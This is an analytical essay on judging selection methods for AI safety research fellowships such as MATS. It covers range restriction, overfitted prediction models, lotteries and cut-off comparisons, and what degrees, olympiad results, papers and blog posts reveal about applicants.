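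But the three cohorts together have 198 fellows, which is just enough. If the true correlation was the same in each, the combined estimate is −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain why MATS found no correlation of 0.2 among its fellows. (Another 77 fellows had ratings but don't appear in the correlations, presumably because they had no CodeSignal score. If MATS admitted them by other routes, they may differ from the rest.)

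The harder problem is that all of these people had already got in.

### Range restriction

Suppose a test correlates at 0.3 with performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top 8% on that test alone. The spread of scores among the admitted people is only about 40% as wide as among all applicants. Differences in their performance come mostly from other things, and the correlation among the admitted people falls to 0.124.

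The standard correction for this is

ρ = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among admitted people, U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those admitted, and ρ is the estimated correlation among all applicants. In this example U is about 2.5, and putting in r = 0.124 gives back 0.3.

If r is zero, however, ρ is also zero, whatever the value of U. A negative correlation becomes more negative. If applicants' scores were twice as spread out as fellows' scores, the −0.18 from summer 2025 would become −0.34. From this formula alone, one might conclude that range restriction can't explain CodeSignal's poor results and that MATS is right.

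The formula assumes that the programme selected on the test alone. MATS didn't, and neither does any other fellowship.

### Selecting on several traits at once

Suppose the software engineer from the earlier example interviews poorly but gets in because of an excellent coding score, while the philosophy graduate does the reverse. People who are poor at both don't get in, and people who are excellent at both are rare. Good coders will therefore tend to be the weaker interviewees among the fellows, even if coding and interviewing are unrelated among applicants. If interviews predict performance, this disadvantage can cancel out the benefit of being a good coder.

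To see how large this effect can be, suppose a programme adds each applicant's test score, T, to their interview score, I, and admits the top 8%. Both scores are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent of each other. T correlates with later performance at 0.3, and I at 0.5.

1. Among the people admitted, the variance of the total T + I falls to about 16% of what it was among applicants.
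2. The variance of T therefore falls from 1 to 0.58, and so does the variance of I. Their covariance, which was zero, becomes −0.42. That is a correlation of −0.73 between two scores that were unrelated in the pool.
3. The covariance of T with performance is now 0.3 × 0.58 − 0.5 × 0.42, or about −0.04. The first term is the test's real value and the second is the penalty for weaker interviews.
4. Dividing by the standard deviations of T and of performance among those admitted (0.76 and 0.85) gives a correlation of about −0.06.

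Fellows chosen on the sum of their test and interview scores perform on average 1.05 standard deviations better than the typical applicant. If the programme had dropped the test and admitted the top 8% on interviews alone, the average would have been 0.93. The test therefore improves selection, but an analyst who saw only the admitted fellows would call it worthless. The analyst would also underrate the interview, because its correlation with performance falls from 0.5 among all applicants to 0.25 among admitted fellows.

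Alexander Small, a physicist, made the same argument about the GRE, a standardised test for entry to American graduate schools. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) used computer simulations to show that successful scientists with low GRE scores, whom critics had pointed to, are to be expected if performance depends on several traits. In the simulations, the correlations among admitted students depended as much on how the university had selected them as on what caused good performance among applicants, and they changed with the weight that admissions gave to each trait.

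MATS's data contain a sign of this effect. MATS reports no single mentor rating that CodeSignal reliably predicts, but the correlation between CodeSignal scores and ratings of mission alignment was negative in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). The combined correlation is −0.25, with an interval from −0.38 to −0.11, which is hard to attribute to chance. Selection on several traits would produce this if MATS accepted some strong coders with modest commitment and some highly committed people with modest coding skills. Alternatively, strong coders may be less committed among applicants in general. MATS could test this by comparing CodeSignal scores with reviewers' scores for AI safety motivation across all applicants.

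The worked example probably overstates how much of the missing correlation this could explain, because it gives the test as much weight as the interview. With equal weights, the test would predict admission with an AUC of about 0.88, but MATS's three figures average 0.73. To get 0.73, the test needs a little under half the weight of everything else. The table below repeats the calculation with that weight and gives the expected correlation among fellows.

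| True correlation of the test with performance, among all applicants | If the rest of the assessment correlates at 0.5 with performance | If it correlates at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

MATS's combined figure was −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05. This is consistent with a test that is useless or slightly useful. It isn't consistent with a correlation of 0.3 unless MATS relied on the test more heavily than the AUC suggests. The calculation assumes that the rest of the assessment is unrelated to coding ability, which can't be quite true, so the numbers are only a guide.

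On this reading, MATS's recommendation is easier to defend than its argument. Adding a test with a correlation of 0.1 to an assessment that already reaches 0.5 would raise the average quality of fellows by only about 2%, a small gain for hours of every applicant's time. Other evidence also suggests a small benefit at most. MATS used a custom version of the test in summer 2026. For that round, MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding CodeSignal to the composite score raised the AUC for predicting whether a stream would rank an applicant from 0.677 to 0.688, a gain that could easily be due to chance. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found that CodeSignal correlated at only 0.15 with a five-hour take-home test among 87 applicants. Range restriction also affects both comparisons.

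### Models that fit noise

If one test predicts little, a model that combines everything in the application might predict more. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* built one for each cohort. The first used five predictors: the CodeSignal score, level of education, and the number of skills the applicant had at each of three levels (familiar, practical experience and expert). The two later models added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and AI safety motivation, making nine predictors.

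If k predictors were pure noise, they would still explain k/(n − 1) of the variance in outcomes among n people, on average. The adjusted figure in the last column is the usual estimate of the variance explained after correcting for this.

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | Variance explained | Expected from noise | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | −1% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
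| Winter 2026 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The first model did no better than random numbers. The second clearly did better than chance, since noise would produce a result that good less than once in a hundred tries. The third is in between, since noise would match it about one time in ten. MATS's summary of "<25%" happens to be about right for the adjusted figures.

The sample sizes are also uncertain. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, which summarises these studies, lists 37 and 58 fellows for the first two models instead of 57 and 67. If those numbers are right, noise would account for 14% and 16%.

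A simpler model gives more consistent results. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* used only the four reviewers' scores, which explained 16% of the variance among 86 fellows from summer 2025 and 18% among 59 from winter 2026. After adjustment, both figures are 12%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. A modest result found in two cohorts is better evidence than a high one found in a single cohort. The same study also tested counts of skills that a language model had extracted from applicants' CVs. These explained 5% and 6% of the variance, when noise alone would explain 4% and 5%. MATS notes that this is an unfair test of its newer system, which turns such evidence into fuller scores before using it.

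MATS reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for models that predict which alumni go on to publish, but warns that these figures are probably optimistic. One of the models used data on only 21 people, 10 of whom had published. With nine predictors and 21 people, an ordinary model would often get an AUC that high from random numbers.

MATS could check how much of a model's fit is noise by testing it on a different cohort, since noise from one cohort wouldn't carry over to the next. The summer 2025 and winter 2026 models use the same nine predictors, so MATS could see how well the summer 2025 weights predict the winter 2026 ratings.

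### Unreliable ratings and the effect of the programme

Mentors' ratings are imprecise, which makes a selection test look less predictive than it is. Suppose two mentors supervised the same fellows and their ratings correlated at 0.5, a figure called the reliability of the rating. The observed correlation between a test and one mentor's ratings is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A test that correlated at 0.3 with how good fellows really were would therefore correlate at only 0.21 with one mentor's ratings. Even a perfect test could explain only half the variance in those ratings.

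Nobody knows how much error the MATS ratings contain. Averaging the four ratings on the form won't remove much of it, since they come from the same person and mostly move together. But MATS could check how well evaluators agree, because some fellows have evaluations from more than one person, which it averages. Until it does, the variance that its models leave unexplained is hard to interpret. MATS attributes much of that variance to things that happen after the application, such as the project and the fit with the mentor, but some of it may come from evaluators disagreeing about what a rating of 7 means.

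The programme also affects fellows' work between the test and the rating. A fellow who codes slowly may join a stream with good engineers and produce clean results, while a mentor may give a strong coder a harder project. Either would weaken the link between coding scores and ratings, even if coding ability mattered a lot at the start.

Rejected applicants have no ratings, and looking only at fellows can make a good test appear useless. One could instead compare jobs or papers across all applicants, but the programme itself improves these for the people it admits. Since those people also had higher scores, the scores would seem to predict success even if the programme had caused all of it.

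### Two student fellowships

Student groups in effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, had much the same argument on a smaller scale. Their fellowships are introductory discussion courses with no research component. The groups measured engagement with the group or the quality of a person's contributions to discussion, so their results are weak evidence about who will become a good researcher. The results are useful mainly because the organisers published their numbers and readers criticised them.

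The Yale group used to recommend being selective. Then its organisers noticed that a few people who had barely got in had become some of the most involved members. They ranked the fellows in each of four rounds from 2019 and 2020 by later engagement, from dropping out to becoming the group's president, and compared the rankings with interview scores. The correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The group withdrew its advice and planned to accept everyone above a basic standard.

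Readers objected that the organisers had looked only at people with high interview scores. One compared this to professional basketball, where height has little to do with pay among players already in the league, even though teams are right to look for tall people. When another reader asked for confidence intervals, the organisers gave one of −0.75 to 0.5 for the first round and nearly as wide for the others. Combining the four rounds would still leave a range of roughly −0.35 to 0.3.

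The organisers reasonably replied that range restriction should have been mild, because they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the spring rounds. They also argued that interviews take a lot of time and can introduce bias, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want to keep them. This second argument is reasonable for a discussion group with room to expand, but weaker for a fellowship with 120 places and more than 2,000 applicants, which has to turn most people away by some method.

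The group at the London School of Economics repeated the exercise after rejecting about 60% of its applicants. It had too many applicants to interview individually, so facilitators watched groups of four to six discuss an article, an estimation problem and a moral trade-off. Total application scores explained about 35% of the variance in fellows' overall performance (a correlation of 0.6), but there were so few fellows that the result was significant only at the 10% level. Total scores did not predict engagement. The group interview score predicted overall performance, and an applicant's existing understanding of effective altruism did so less strongly. Written evidence of altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment did not predict it.

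The interview probably worked because it closely resembled the fellowship itself. But facilitators also scored the discussions during the fellowship, and some may have been influenced by remembering who had impressed them at the interview. The more detailed model explained 69% of the variance, but that figure is even less trustworthy. The organisers raised it from 35% by splitting the interview score into its parts, and adding predictors to a model of a very small group increases the variance explained even if the predictors are irrelevant.

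The LSE group also found that, among everyone who applied, those admitted to the fellowship were more likely to engage with the group than those who were not. The difference disappeared after controlling for application scores, so the fellowship itself seemed to add little engagement, at least in the one term the organisers could observe.

### Studies that would do better

The easiest improvement is to give a test without using it to select applicants. Yale's organisers planned to do this with a new checklist, which they would score during interviews but ignore when deciding whom to admit. A research fellowship could hide coding scores from its reviewers for one round, or for a random half of applicants. In the worked example above, if the programme selected on interviews alone, the correlation between test scores and performance among the fellows would be about 0.34 instead of −0.06. Detecting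 that correlation would take around 66 fellows, or about twice as many if the ratings were as unreliable as in the earlier example. Some distortion would remain if coding ability also affects how applicants do in the interview.

Comparing the average quality of fellows chosen with and without the test would be much less efficient. In the example, the expected difference is 0.12 standard deviations, which would take around 800 fellows in each group to detect.

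Following up rejected applicants takes more effort but gives a far larger sample. They make up over 90% of the pool, so their scores vary widely, and none of them has had the programme's help. In the worked example, the test would correlate at 0.22 with later performance among rejected applicants, which is much closer to the true figure than the correlation among fellows. Their performance is hard to measure, though, because nobody has supervised them for three months. A follow-up would have to rely on jobs and papers, despite their faults as outcome measures.

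A programme can also compare applicants who scored just above and just below a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. In a hypothetical example, the share of applicants working in alignment 18 months later rises steadily from 10% among the lowest scorers to 30% just below the cut-off. It jumps to 45% just above the cut-off, then rises to 60% among the highest scorers. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off were almost equally good when they applied, so the programme must have caused most of the 15-percentage-point jump. The rise on each side shows how well the score predicts success.

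Comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off works only if the cut-off decides who gets in, and MATS's composite score provides a poor one. In summer 2026, 16% of Empirical applicants in the lowest fifth by composite score reached stream review, according to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*. In the second-highest fifth, 58% did, but streams ranked only 8%. Passing the cut-off therefore changed most applicants' chances of a place very little. It would be better to compare the 126 people who got offers with the 63 whom mentors ranked but MATS put on the waitlist.

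Random admission would give a cleaner comparison still. MATS could make 90 offers as usual and draw the remaining 36 by lot from the other 99 ranked applicants, so that winners and losers differed only by chance. With groups this small, one round could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 percentage points or more in an outcome such as working in alignment. Detecting a gap half that size would take four rounds. A lottery near the cut-off is also better for measuring the programme's effect than for checking a test. Applicants near the cut-off have similar total scores, so those with better coding scores have worse scores elsewhere. Comparing them would show whether the scores are weighted correctly, but it could miss the value of a test that had already kept weak applicants out.

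No alignment fellowship seems to have published any study of this kind. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR, ARENA and the Anthropic fellowship. None had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial, and none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, proposes that programmes look up whether past applicants were working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision on their application, and whether they had published. Much of this information is public. Most cohorts are too small to analyse separately, so programmes would have to pool their data. They would also need past applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their scores.

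Kidd objected in the comments to randomising a MATS round, arguing that advanced AI may be only a few years away and that choosing even slightly worse fellows for the best mentors could do serious harm. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, so MATS can't easily impose a lottery on them. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had done detailed but unpublished investigations of MATS's impact. The objection to lotteries has some force, but it doesn't apply to a follow-up of people MATS has already rejected, because nobody would lose a place and mentors wouldn't have to do anything differently.

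Another commenter, who works with the training programme ML4Good, argued that most of a programme's value may come from its best two or three participants, who are never near the cut-off, so cut-off comparisons would miss it. This matters less for checking a test than for judging whether a programme is worth funding, because a follow-up of everyone who applied would include the high scorers who got in and any applicants who later excelled despite low scores. ML4Good has said it will aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

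The closest thing to such a check in MATS's published data involves 14 applicants who reached stream review in summer 2026 because their coding scores were in the top tenth. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 applicants with the lowest composite scores among those who advanced in the normal way. MATS concludes that the route "added clear value". But the strong coders also had much higher composite scores, averaging 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone at that stage, while the comparison group averaged 0.06. Being ranked also shows only that a mentor liked the application.

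Dutch medical schools have gone much further in checking their selection methods. Under an earlier admissions system, applicants whom a school had rejected could still get in through a lottery, and then took the same course as the students it had selected. *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students* is one of several studies that use this system, and it compares the groups after one or more steps of selection. *The effect of curriculum sample selection for medical school* (de Visser, Fluit and colleagues, 2016) examines a procedure at Radboud University in which applicants took a short online course and then sat an exam on it, much like a work test.

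Lucieer, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2015), in *Non-cognitive selected students do not outperform lottery-admitted students*, found that medical students chosen on non-cognitive criteria did no better in the pre-clinical years than those admitted by lottery. A review, *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions*, reports that some studies find higher grades or fewer dropouts among selected students, but many find no significant difference, and the gaps tend to shrink as students progress. Selection might matter more or less for alignment research, because each fellow works on a different project, whereas medical students all sit the same exams. A fellowship could begin to find out by admitting even ten or twenty randomly chosen rejected applicants each round.

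## Degrees, elite institutions, olympiad results and first papers

Selectors use degrees, places at famous universities, olympiad medals and accepted papers as proxies for how good an applicant's research will be, which is hard to observe directly. Checking these proxies takes selectors almost no effort, because admissions offices, examiners and journal reviewers have already judged the applicant.

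A credential can predict later research because it reflects ability the person already had, because earning it taught them something, or because it led to opportunities. An olympiad gold medallist may be unusually good at solving problems, may have learned a lot of mathematics while preparing, and may get into a better university because of the medal. Ability and training are both useful to a fellowship, though the fellowship can provide some of the training itself. The effect of opportunities is more misleading, because they can improve someone's later record even if that person started out no better than anyone else.

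A degree from a famous university can predict publication without indicating ability, because it can help people get jobs in strong research groups. Suppose 1,000 equally able students want such jobs. Half of the 100 with degrees from a famous university get one, compared with a tenth of the other 900. Within three years, 60% of people in strong groups publish, compared with 20% of people elsewhere. So 40% of the famous university's graduates publish, compared with 24% of the rest. A fellowship that preferred those graduates would gain nothing, because they are no more able than the others and it gives everyone it admits the same opportunities.

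Separating these explanations requires comparing people with the same measured ability but different opportunities, or people who won or missed a credential by luck. Research on mathematics olympiads has come closest to making both comparisons.

### Olympiad results

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition in which each country sends up to six secondary-school students to attempt six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used databases of mathematics doctorates and publications to follow all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. About 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics. Among competitors from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The link between scores and doctorates is equivalent to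 a modest correlation of roughly 0.2. Range restriction weakens this correlation, since everyone in the study had already made a national team.

The differences are larger for rare achievements. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics programmes. This ratio is based on fewer than ten winners among the 4,710. The medal also goes only to mathematicians aged 40 or under, which favours people who started early.

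An olympiad medal might help someone's career regardless of their ability. People put medals on their CVs but rarely their scores, so if the medal itself matters, someone just above a cut-off should do better than someone just below it. Agarwal and Gaule made this comparison in an online appendix and estimated that a better medal raised the chance of a doctorate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3.5 to 6.3. Medal cut-offs are around ten points apart, and scoring ten points higher is associated with a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of a doctorate. The medal therefore probably explains little of the link between scores and careers, though the top of the interval would allow about six-tenths of it. The comparison can't measure any advantage from being on a team, because everyone in the study was on one.

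Training explains part of the scores. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 620 gifted students from 44 countries were assigned either to an 18-week course in advanced combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, or to independent study. Among those who later reached the IMO, students assigned to the course did better on the combinatorics problems. However, many students didn't keep up with the course, and the large gains came from sustained work rather than access alone.

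The gap between countries is the clearest evidence about opportunity. Among participants with the same IMO score, those from low-income countries were about 16 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to get a mathematics doctorate, and about half as likely to get one from a top-ten school. Agarwal and Gaule also report that participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations, but they read coefficients on a logarithmic scale directly as percentages. The correct differences are about 29% and 43%, which are still large.

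Agarwal, writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D (2025), suggests that these medallists may lack access to top universities, institutional support and global networks. But students in poorer countries may also train harder for the competition, in which case the same score would reflect less ability. Others may enter mainly to win a university place, or may leave mathematics for better-paid work. The 2020 study couldn't separate these explanations. The difference matters when a selector compares two applicants with equal scores but unequal publication records. If access explains the gap, judging by papers would underrate the applicant from the poorer country, while if extra training explains it, judging by scores would overrate them.

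Olympiad results also miss most good scientists. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) found that only 107 (5%) of 2,124 winners of major science prizes between 2010 and 2023 had competed in one of the five main science olympiads. One in 56 IMO gold medallists had won a major prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison. Selectors can therefore learn almost nothing from the lack of a gold medal, though having one is a strong reason to look at someone.

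The subject of the olympiad matters too. IMO participants won 82% of the prizes that went to olympiad competitors. Informatics olympiad participants won only ten prizes, although their subject is closer to the programming that much alignment research requires, and biology olympiad participants won none. Of the top 100 scorers in each subject in 2000, 65% of the mathematics competitors earned doctorates, compared with only 46% of the informatics competitors. Well-paid software jobs could explain some of that difference.

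Nobody seems to have tracked how olympiad medallists do in alignment research. Agarwal and colleagues point out that three members of OpenAI's founding team had competed in olympiads, but that is an anecdote about people who succeeded. Olympiad results are probably most informative for mathematical alignment work. Contestants have a few hours to solve problems that someone else chose and that are known to have solutions, so their scores don't show who would notice in the first week that an experimental research question is badly posed, rather than spend three months on it.

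### Elite universities, grades and admission tests

Caltech's record doesn't show that a selector should prefer Caltech graduates, because the university chose able students, taught them well and gave them a famous name. Studies of doctoral students are more useful because they compare people who later had similar opportunities. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) describes an earlier analysis at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) in which the ranking of a student's undergraduate university didn't predict success in the doctorate. The measure of success was subjective, and some UCSF graduates disputed it.

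Hall and colleagues counted papers instead. They followed 280 students who began biomedical doctorates at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Students with three or more first-author papers had almost the same grades and GRE scores at entry as those with none, and had done no more research beforehand. Only the ratings from previous supervisors and other referees differed. On a scale where 1 is "exceptional" and 5 is the lowest rating, the most productive students averaged 1.60, and students who had only contributed to other people's papers averaged 1.93. Students with no papers averaged 1.82, which was not reliably different from the most productive group's average.

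The largest study of this kind concerns American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to become researchers. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) used data on 4,659 graduates of 80 programmes and more detailed data on 593 students at the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. They trained a model on 70% of the people and tested it on the other 30% to avoid fitting noise. Grades, admission test scores and the length of the gap after college did not predict who finished quickly, who went into research-oriented workplaces or who spent at least half their time on research. In the smaller dataset, adding the admissions committee's overall scores, which took interviews into account, did not help identify the 70 students who dropped out.

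This is good evidence against choosing between well-qualified people on small differences in grades, but weaker evidence that grades are useless. Brass and colleagues required an AUC of at least 0.70 for an acceptable prediction, so a signal that correlated with the outcome at 0.2 would have fallen short, with an AUC only a little over 0.6. Their career outcome was also broad. It counted any job in academia, government, a research institute or the drug industry as a success, and about 80% of graduates had one, so it didn't distinguish brilliant scientists from mediocre ones. They also studied only admitted students, as they acknowledge.

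*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* makes that last objection to a whole group of studies, arguing that selective programmes can't show how students with low scores would have done. Between 2007 and 2011, a small programme at Vanderbilt University admitted 32 people from under-represented groups based on their references, personal statements and interviews. It ignored their GRE scores, which ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, analysed the 28 who finished their doctorates. Their medians were 5.5 papers and 2 first-author papers, compared with 5 and 2 for 209 students admitted in the usual way over the same period.

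Sealy and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that the data rule out even mild relationships between scores and outcomes. Students who scored 20 percentile points higher on the quantitative test had 15% more papers, with an interval from 5% fewer to 39% more. For students at the 80th percentile compared with those at the 20th, the interval runs from 14% fewer papers to about 2.7 times as many. The study does show that a programme can ignore test scores and still find productive students if it reads the rest of the application carefully.

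Alignment fellowships are much shorter than biomedical doctorates, which could matter. A doctoral student has five or six years to make up for a weak start, while a fellow has about three months, so already knowing the methods is a larger advantage for a fellow. But a fellowship choosing among its last few hundred applicants, nearly all of whom have good grades, is in much the same position as the programmes in these studies.

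### Degrees and backgrounds at MATS

Most MATS applicants have at least one degree. In winter 2026, the highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 35% of applicants, a master's for 36% and a doctorate for 28%, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

Education level seems to be a weak predictor of how fellows perform. It was one of the predictors in the winter 2024–25 model of mentor ratings, which explained only 8% of the variance, no more than random numbers would. Education alone therefore can't have correlated with those ratings at more than 0.28, and the true figure was probably much smaller. MATS found no application feature that was a strong predictor in all three cohorts it examined.

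Referees are an indirect sign of where people trained. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in winter 2026, mentors gave the 40 fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning an average rating of 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the other 46. Yet in the next round, applicants with such a referee were more likely to appear on a stream's ranked list (11.3% versus 7.1%), according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. A background in academic machine learning may help people get in without helping them do better there. The lower ratings could also be due to chance or, as with the coding test, to looking only at people who had already got in.

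MATS also discounted experience in other fields. In summer 2026 it cut an applicant's research-skills score by 40% if their experience was distant from the work of the streams they had applied to, and by 15% if it was adjacent. A physicist with excellent papers could get the larger cut. In the previous cohort, however, the nine fellows with a referee from another science or engineering field had the highest average rating of any group, at 7.90. Nine fellows are too few to show whether the discount is justified, but MATS should check it against mentor ratings once it has them for the summer 2026 fellows.

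### What a publication record predicts

Reviewers scored applicants' publication records in summer 2025 and winter 2026. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* presents this score as the clearest signal to keep, because it predicted both mentor ratings and later papers. But the AUCs it cites in support belong to whole models with several predictors, and two of those models didn't include the score. The detailed figures for later papers, from MATS, are:

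| Cohort | People in the model | Had published | AUC | 95% interval | Did the model include the publication score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.54–0.88 | No |
| Winter 2024–25 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.54–0.94 | No |
| Summer 2025 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.56–0.97 | Yes |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.59–0.88 | Yes |

The AUCs, which are probably optimistic, are about as high without the publication score as with it.

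The summer 2025 model also leaves out most of the successful fellows. MATS put the 75 people who continued into the extension in a separate group, so the model covers only the 21 who didn't. In winter 2026, the 13 people with papers had published within about six months of starting. Some had probably begun those papers before they arrived, and people who have already published are more likely to have another paper on the way.

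Publication record is also only modestly correlated with mentor ratings. Reviewers' four scores together explained at most 18% of the variance in those ratings, so even if publication record accounted for all of that, the correlation would be only about 0.4. It may still be the best single predictor MATS has, because past papers, unlike degrees, are samples of the work fellows are expected to do.

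Papers written during a doctorate may be less useful for predicting a whole career. Brass and colleagues found that the number of papers students wrote during their doctorates, and the standing of the journals, didn't help predict whether the students ended up in a research-oriented workplace. This test included only 255 people, and its outcome is so broad that the result is hard to apply to research quality.

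### Applicants with no papers

A first paper may reflect ability, or just that the applicant met a willing supervisor early. How much the lack of a paper tells you depends on the applicant's opportunities. Suppose 30% of applicants would make strong researchers and that, among applicants who have worked in a research group, 60% of the strong ones and 20% of the others have a paper. Suppose also that among those who never had the chance to work in one, the figures are 6% and 2%.

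In both groups, a paper raises the probability that someone is strong from 30% to 56%. Having no paper lowers it to 18% for someone who worked in a research group, but only to 29% for someone who didn't. If the groups are the same size and a selector ignores the difference between them, the selector will estimate 24% for everyone without a paper, which is too high for the student who spent two years in a laboratory and too low for the self-taught engineer.

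A selector can avoid much of this error by asking applicants how long they have done research, who supervised them and what they were free to choose. The answers would also help in judging applicants who have papers. A student may be the fourth author on a paper whose question, method and code came from the supervisor, while another applicant may have come up with a research question alone and published nothing because the experiment failed.

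### Sorting thousands of applications

The main argument for using credentials is that they save time. MATS had 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, and spending ten minutes on each application would take about 367 hours. Checking for a doctorate or an olympiad medal takes seconds and requires no new work from the applicant, whereas a coding test can take them up to five hours. Credentials are also hard to fake, because universities can confirm degrees, the IMO publishes individual results, and anyone can look up a paper.

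Credentials are a better reason to advance applicants than to reject them. A programme could safely advance every IMO gold medallist, because there are so few that each mistake adds only one interview. Rejecting everyone without a doctorate would be much riskier, since it would have removed most of the winter 2026 applicants for lacking a credential that has shown no clear link with mentor ratings.

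Such a rule would also exclude people who taught themselves, and it would be a poor way to find people who choose good problems, because teachers set the exams and supervisors often choose doctoral topics. Agarwal and Gaule note that people can become successful mathematicians without doing well at olympiad problems, since some dislike that kind of competition and others come to the subject later. This applies even more to alignment, which few schools teach and many people discover only after starting another career.

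Some alignment employers have dropped formal requirements, as Anthropic has for its fellowship. This encourages people to apply who would otherwise have ruled themselves out, but a reviewer may still prefer the applicant with a doctorate when two applications look equally good. Anthropic could show how much difference the policy makes by publishing the share of applicants and of fellows who had neither a doctorate nor a paper.

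## Blog posts, forum writing and AI-written applications

Anyone can publish a blog post in an afternoon, without a supervisor or reviewers. Much of the informal debate about alignment happens on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, so a mentor may have read an applicant's posts before the application arrives. MATS counts blog posts, like papers and open-source projects, as evidence that someone can learn quickly and do research. It also advises applicants to publish their findings to earn good references.

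A post can show a selector things that a CV can't. Suppose the philosophy graduate from the earlier example, who has no research to list, writes 2,000 words on how to catch a model that behaves well only when it expects to be watched. The choice of topic is slight evidence of research taste, because an experiment could help answer this question, whereas an essay on whether AI is dangerous would mostly repeat other people's arguments. The graduate raises the objection that a model can't tell a test from real use, and replies that test prompts may be shorter and tidier than real ones, which a reader could check. The graduate claims only that this difference might reveal the test, and explains what result would prove the idea wrong.

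A mentor who reads the post closely can judge each of these steps and whether an outsider could follow the explanation. The mentor can learn little from one post about calibration, meaning whether someone's confidence matches how often they are right. With twenty posts from the last three years, the mentor can check which claims held up. But more posts of this kind wouldn't show whether the graduate could run the experiment.

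### What selectors look for in writing

SPAR tells applicants to cite particular papers or topics that guide their interests, because a statement like "I follow discussions and read papers" gives a mentor nothing to assess. It also wants them to explain why a proposed solution would work, why they would run any experiment, and what data they would expect from it.

Neel Nanda relies on writing more heavily than most mentors. Applicants to Nanda's stream spend about 12 hours on a small research problem and submit an account of what they learned. They get up to two more hours to write a summary. Nanda looks for clear writing, scepticism and good choices of problem as well as technical skill, and the ideal application teaches the reader something new. Five of the eight fellows in summer 2025 had little previous experience of interpretability, so a strong application can help someone with little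 track record. The application alone doesn't secure a place, because Nanda puts the best applicants through a trial of several weeks before choosing fellows.

Other mentors may care less about such writing. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes which parts of an applicant's CV came up in interviews for the summer 2024 programme. Mentors seemed most interested in two technical projects: WMDP, a benchmark used in research on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and work at the evaluation organisation METR on how well models can act autonomously. They asked little about more conceptual work, such as a survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's own interests counts for much more than other experience.

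That is one person's impression, and few applicants have two projects that strong. A mentor with nothing else to read might pay more attention to an essay. Stories about posts that led to jobs would not settle the question either, since people whose posts didn't lead to jobs seldom write about it. No fellowship seems to have published a test of whether applicants' posts predict how well they do as fellows.

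### Reading a post or counting its votes

A programme with more than 2,000 applicants can't read all their posts closely, so a summary score is tempting. LessWrong already has one, called karma, which is based on readers' votes. Votes from users with more karma count for more.

Karma depends heavily on how many people see a post and how many already agree with it. If 4,000 people open a post about this week's new model and 3% vote for it, it gets 120 votes. If 400 people open a careful post about an obscure training problem and 15% vote for it, it gets 60 votes, half as many, even though its readers were five times as likely to vote for it.

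Simon Lermen, who was a fellow in two MATS cohorts, has suggested that MATS needs a measure beyond academic results, coding and machine-learning experience. Lermen tentatively proposed something like LessWrong karma but harder to "Goodhart", a reference to Goodhart's law that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. If applicants could earn places through karma, they would write about whatever is popular, avoid telling respected users they are wrong, and ask their friends to vote for them.

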